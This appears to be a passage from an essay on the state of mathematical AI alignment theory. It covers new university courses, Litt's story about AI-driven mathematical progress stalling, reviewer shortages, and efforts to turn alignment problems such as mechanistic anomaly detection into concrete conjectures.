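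University theorists are also taking up the subject. Aaronson has announced a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* sets out a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania that covers debate, off switches, and checks on the assumptions behind guarantees. These courses could train people to judge definitions as well as prove theorems. Aaronson wants people to keep trying to understand what AI proves, because otherwise they will have to leave applying the ideas to AI too.

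Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt stresses that the story isn't a prediction, though it begins with an explosion of new results that has already started. Alignment theory had too few reviewers even before this explosion. If AI multiplies the number of papers by ten, the field will need a way to decide which are worth a person's time.

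Halberstadt's advice to turn alignment into concrete mathematics resembles MIRI's search in 2013 for problems that mathematicians could solve without sharing its worries about AI. AI models could work on such problems too, but theorists still have to find them. By mid-2026 nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a conjecture that a model could try to prove.
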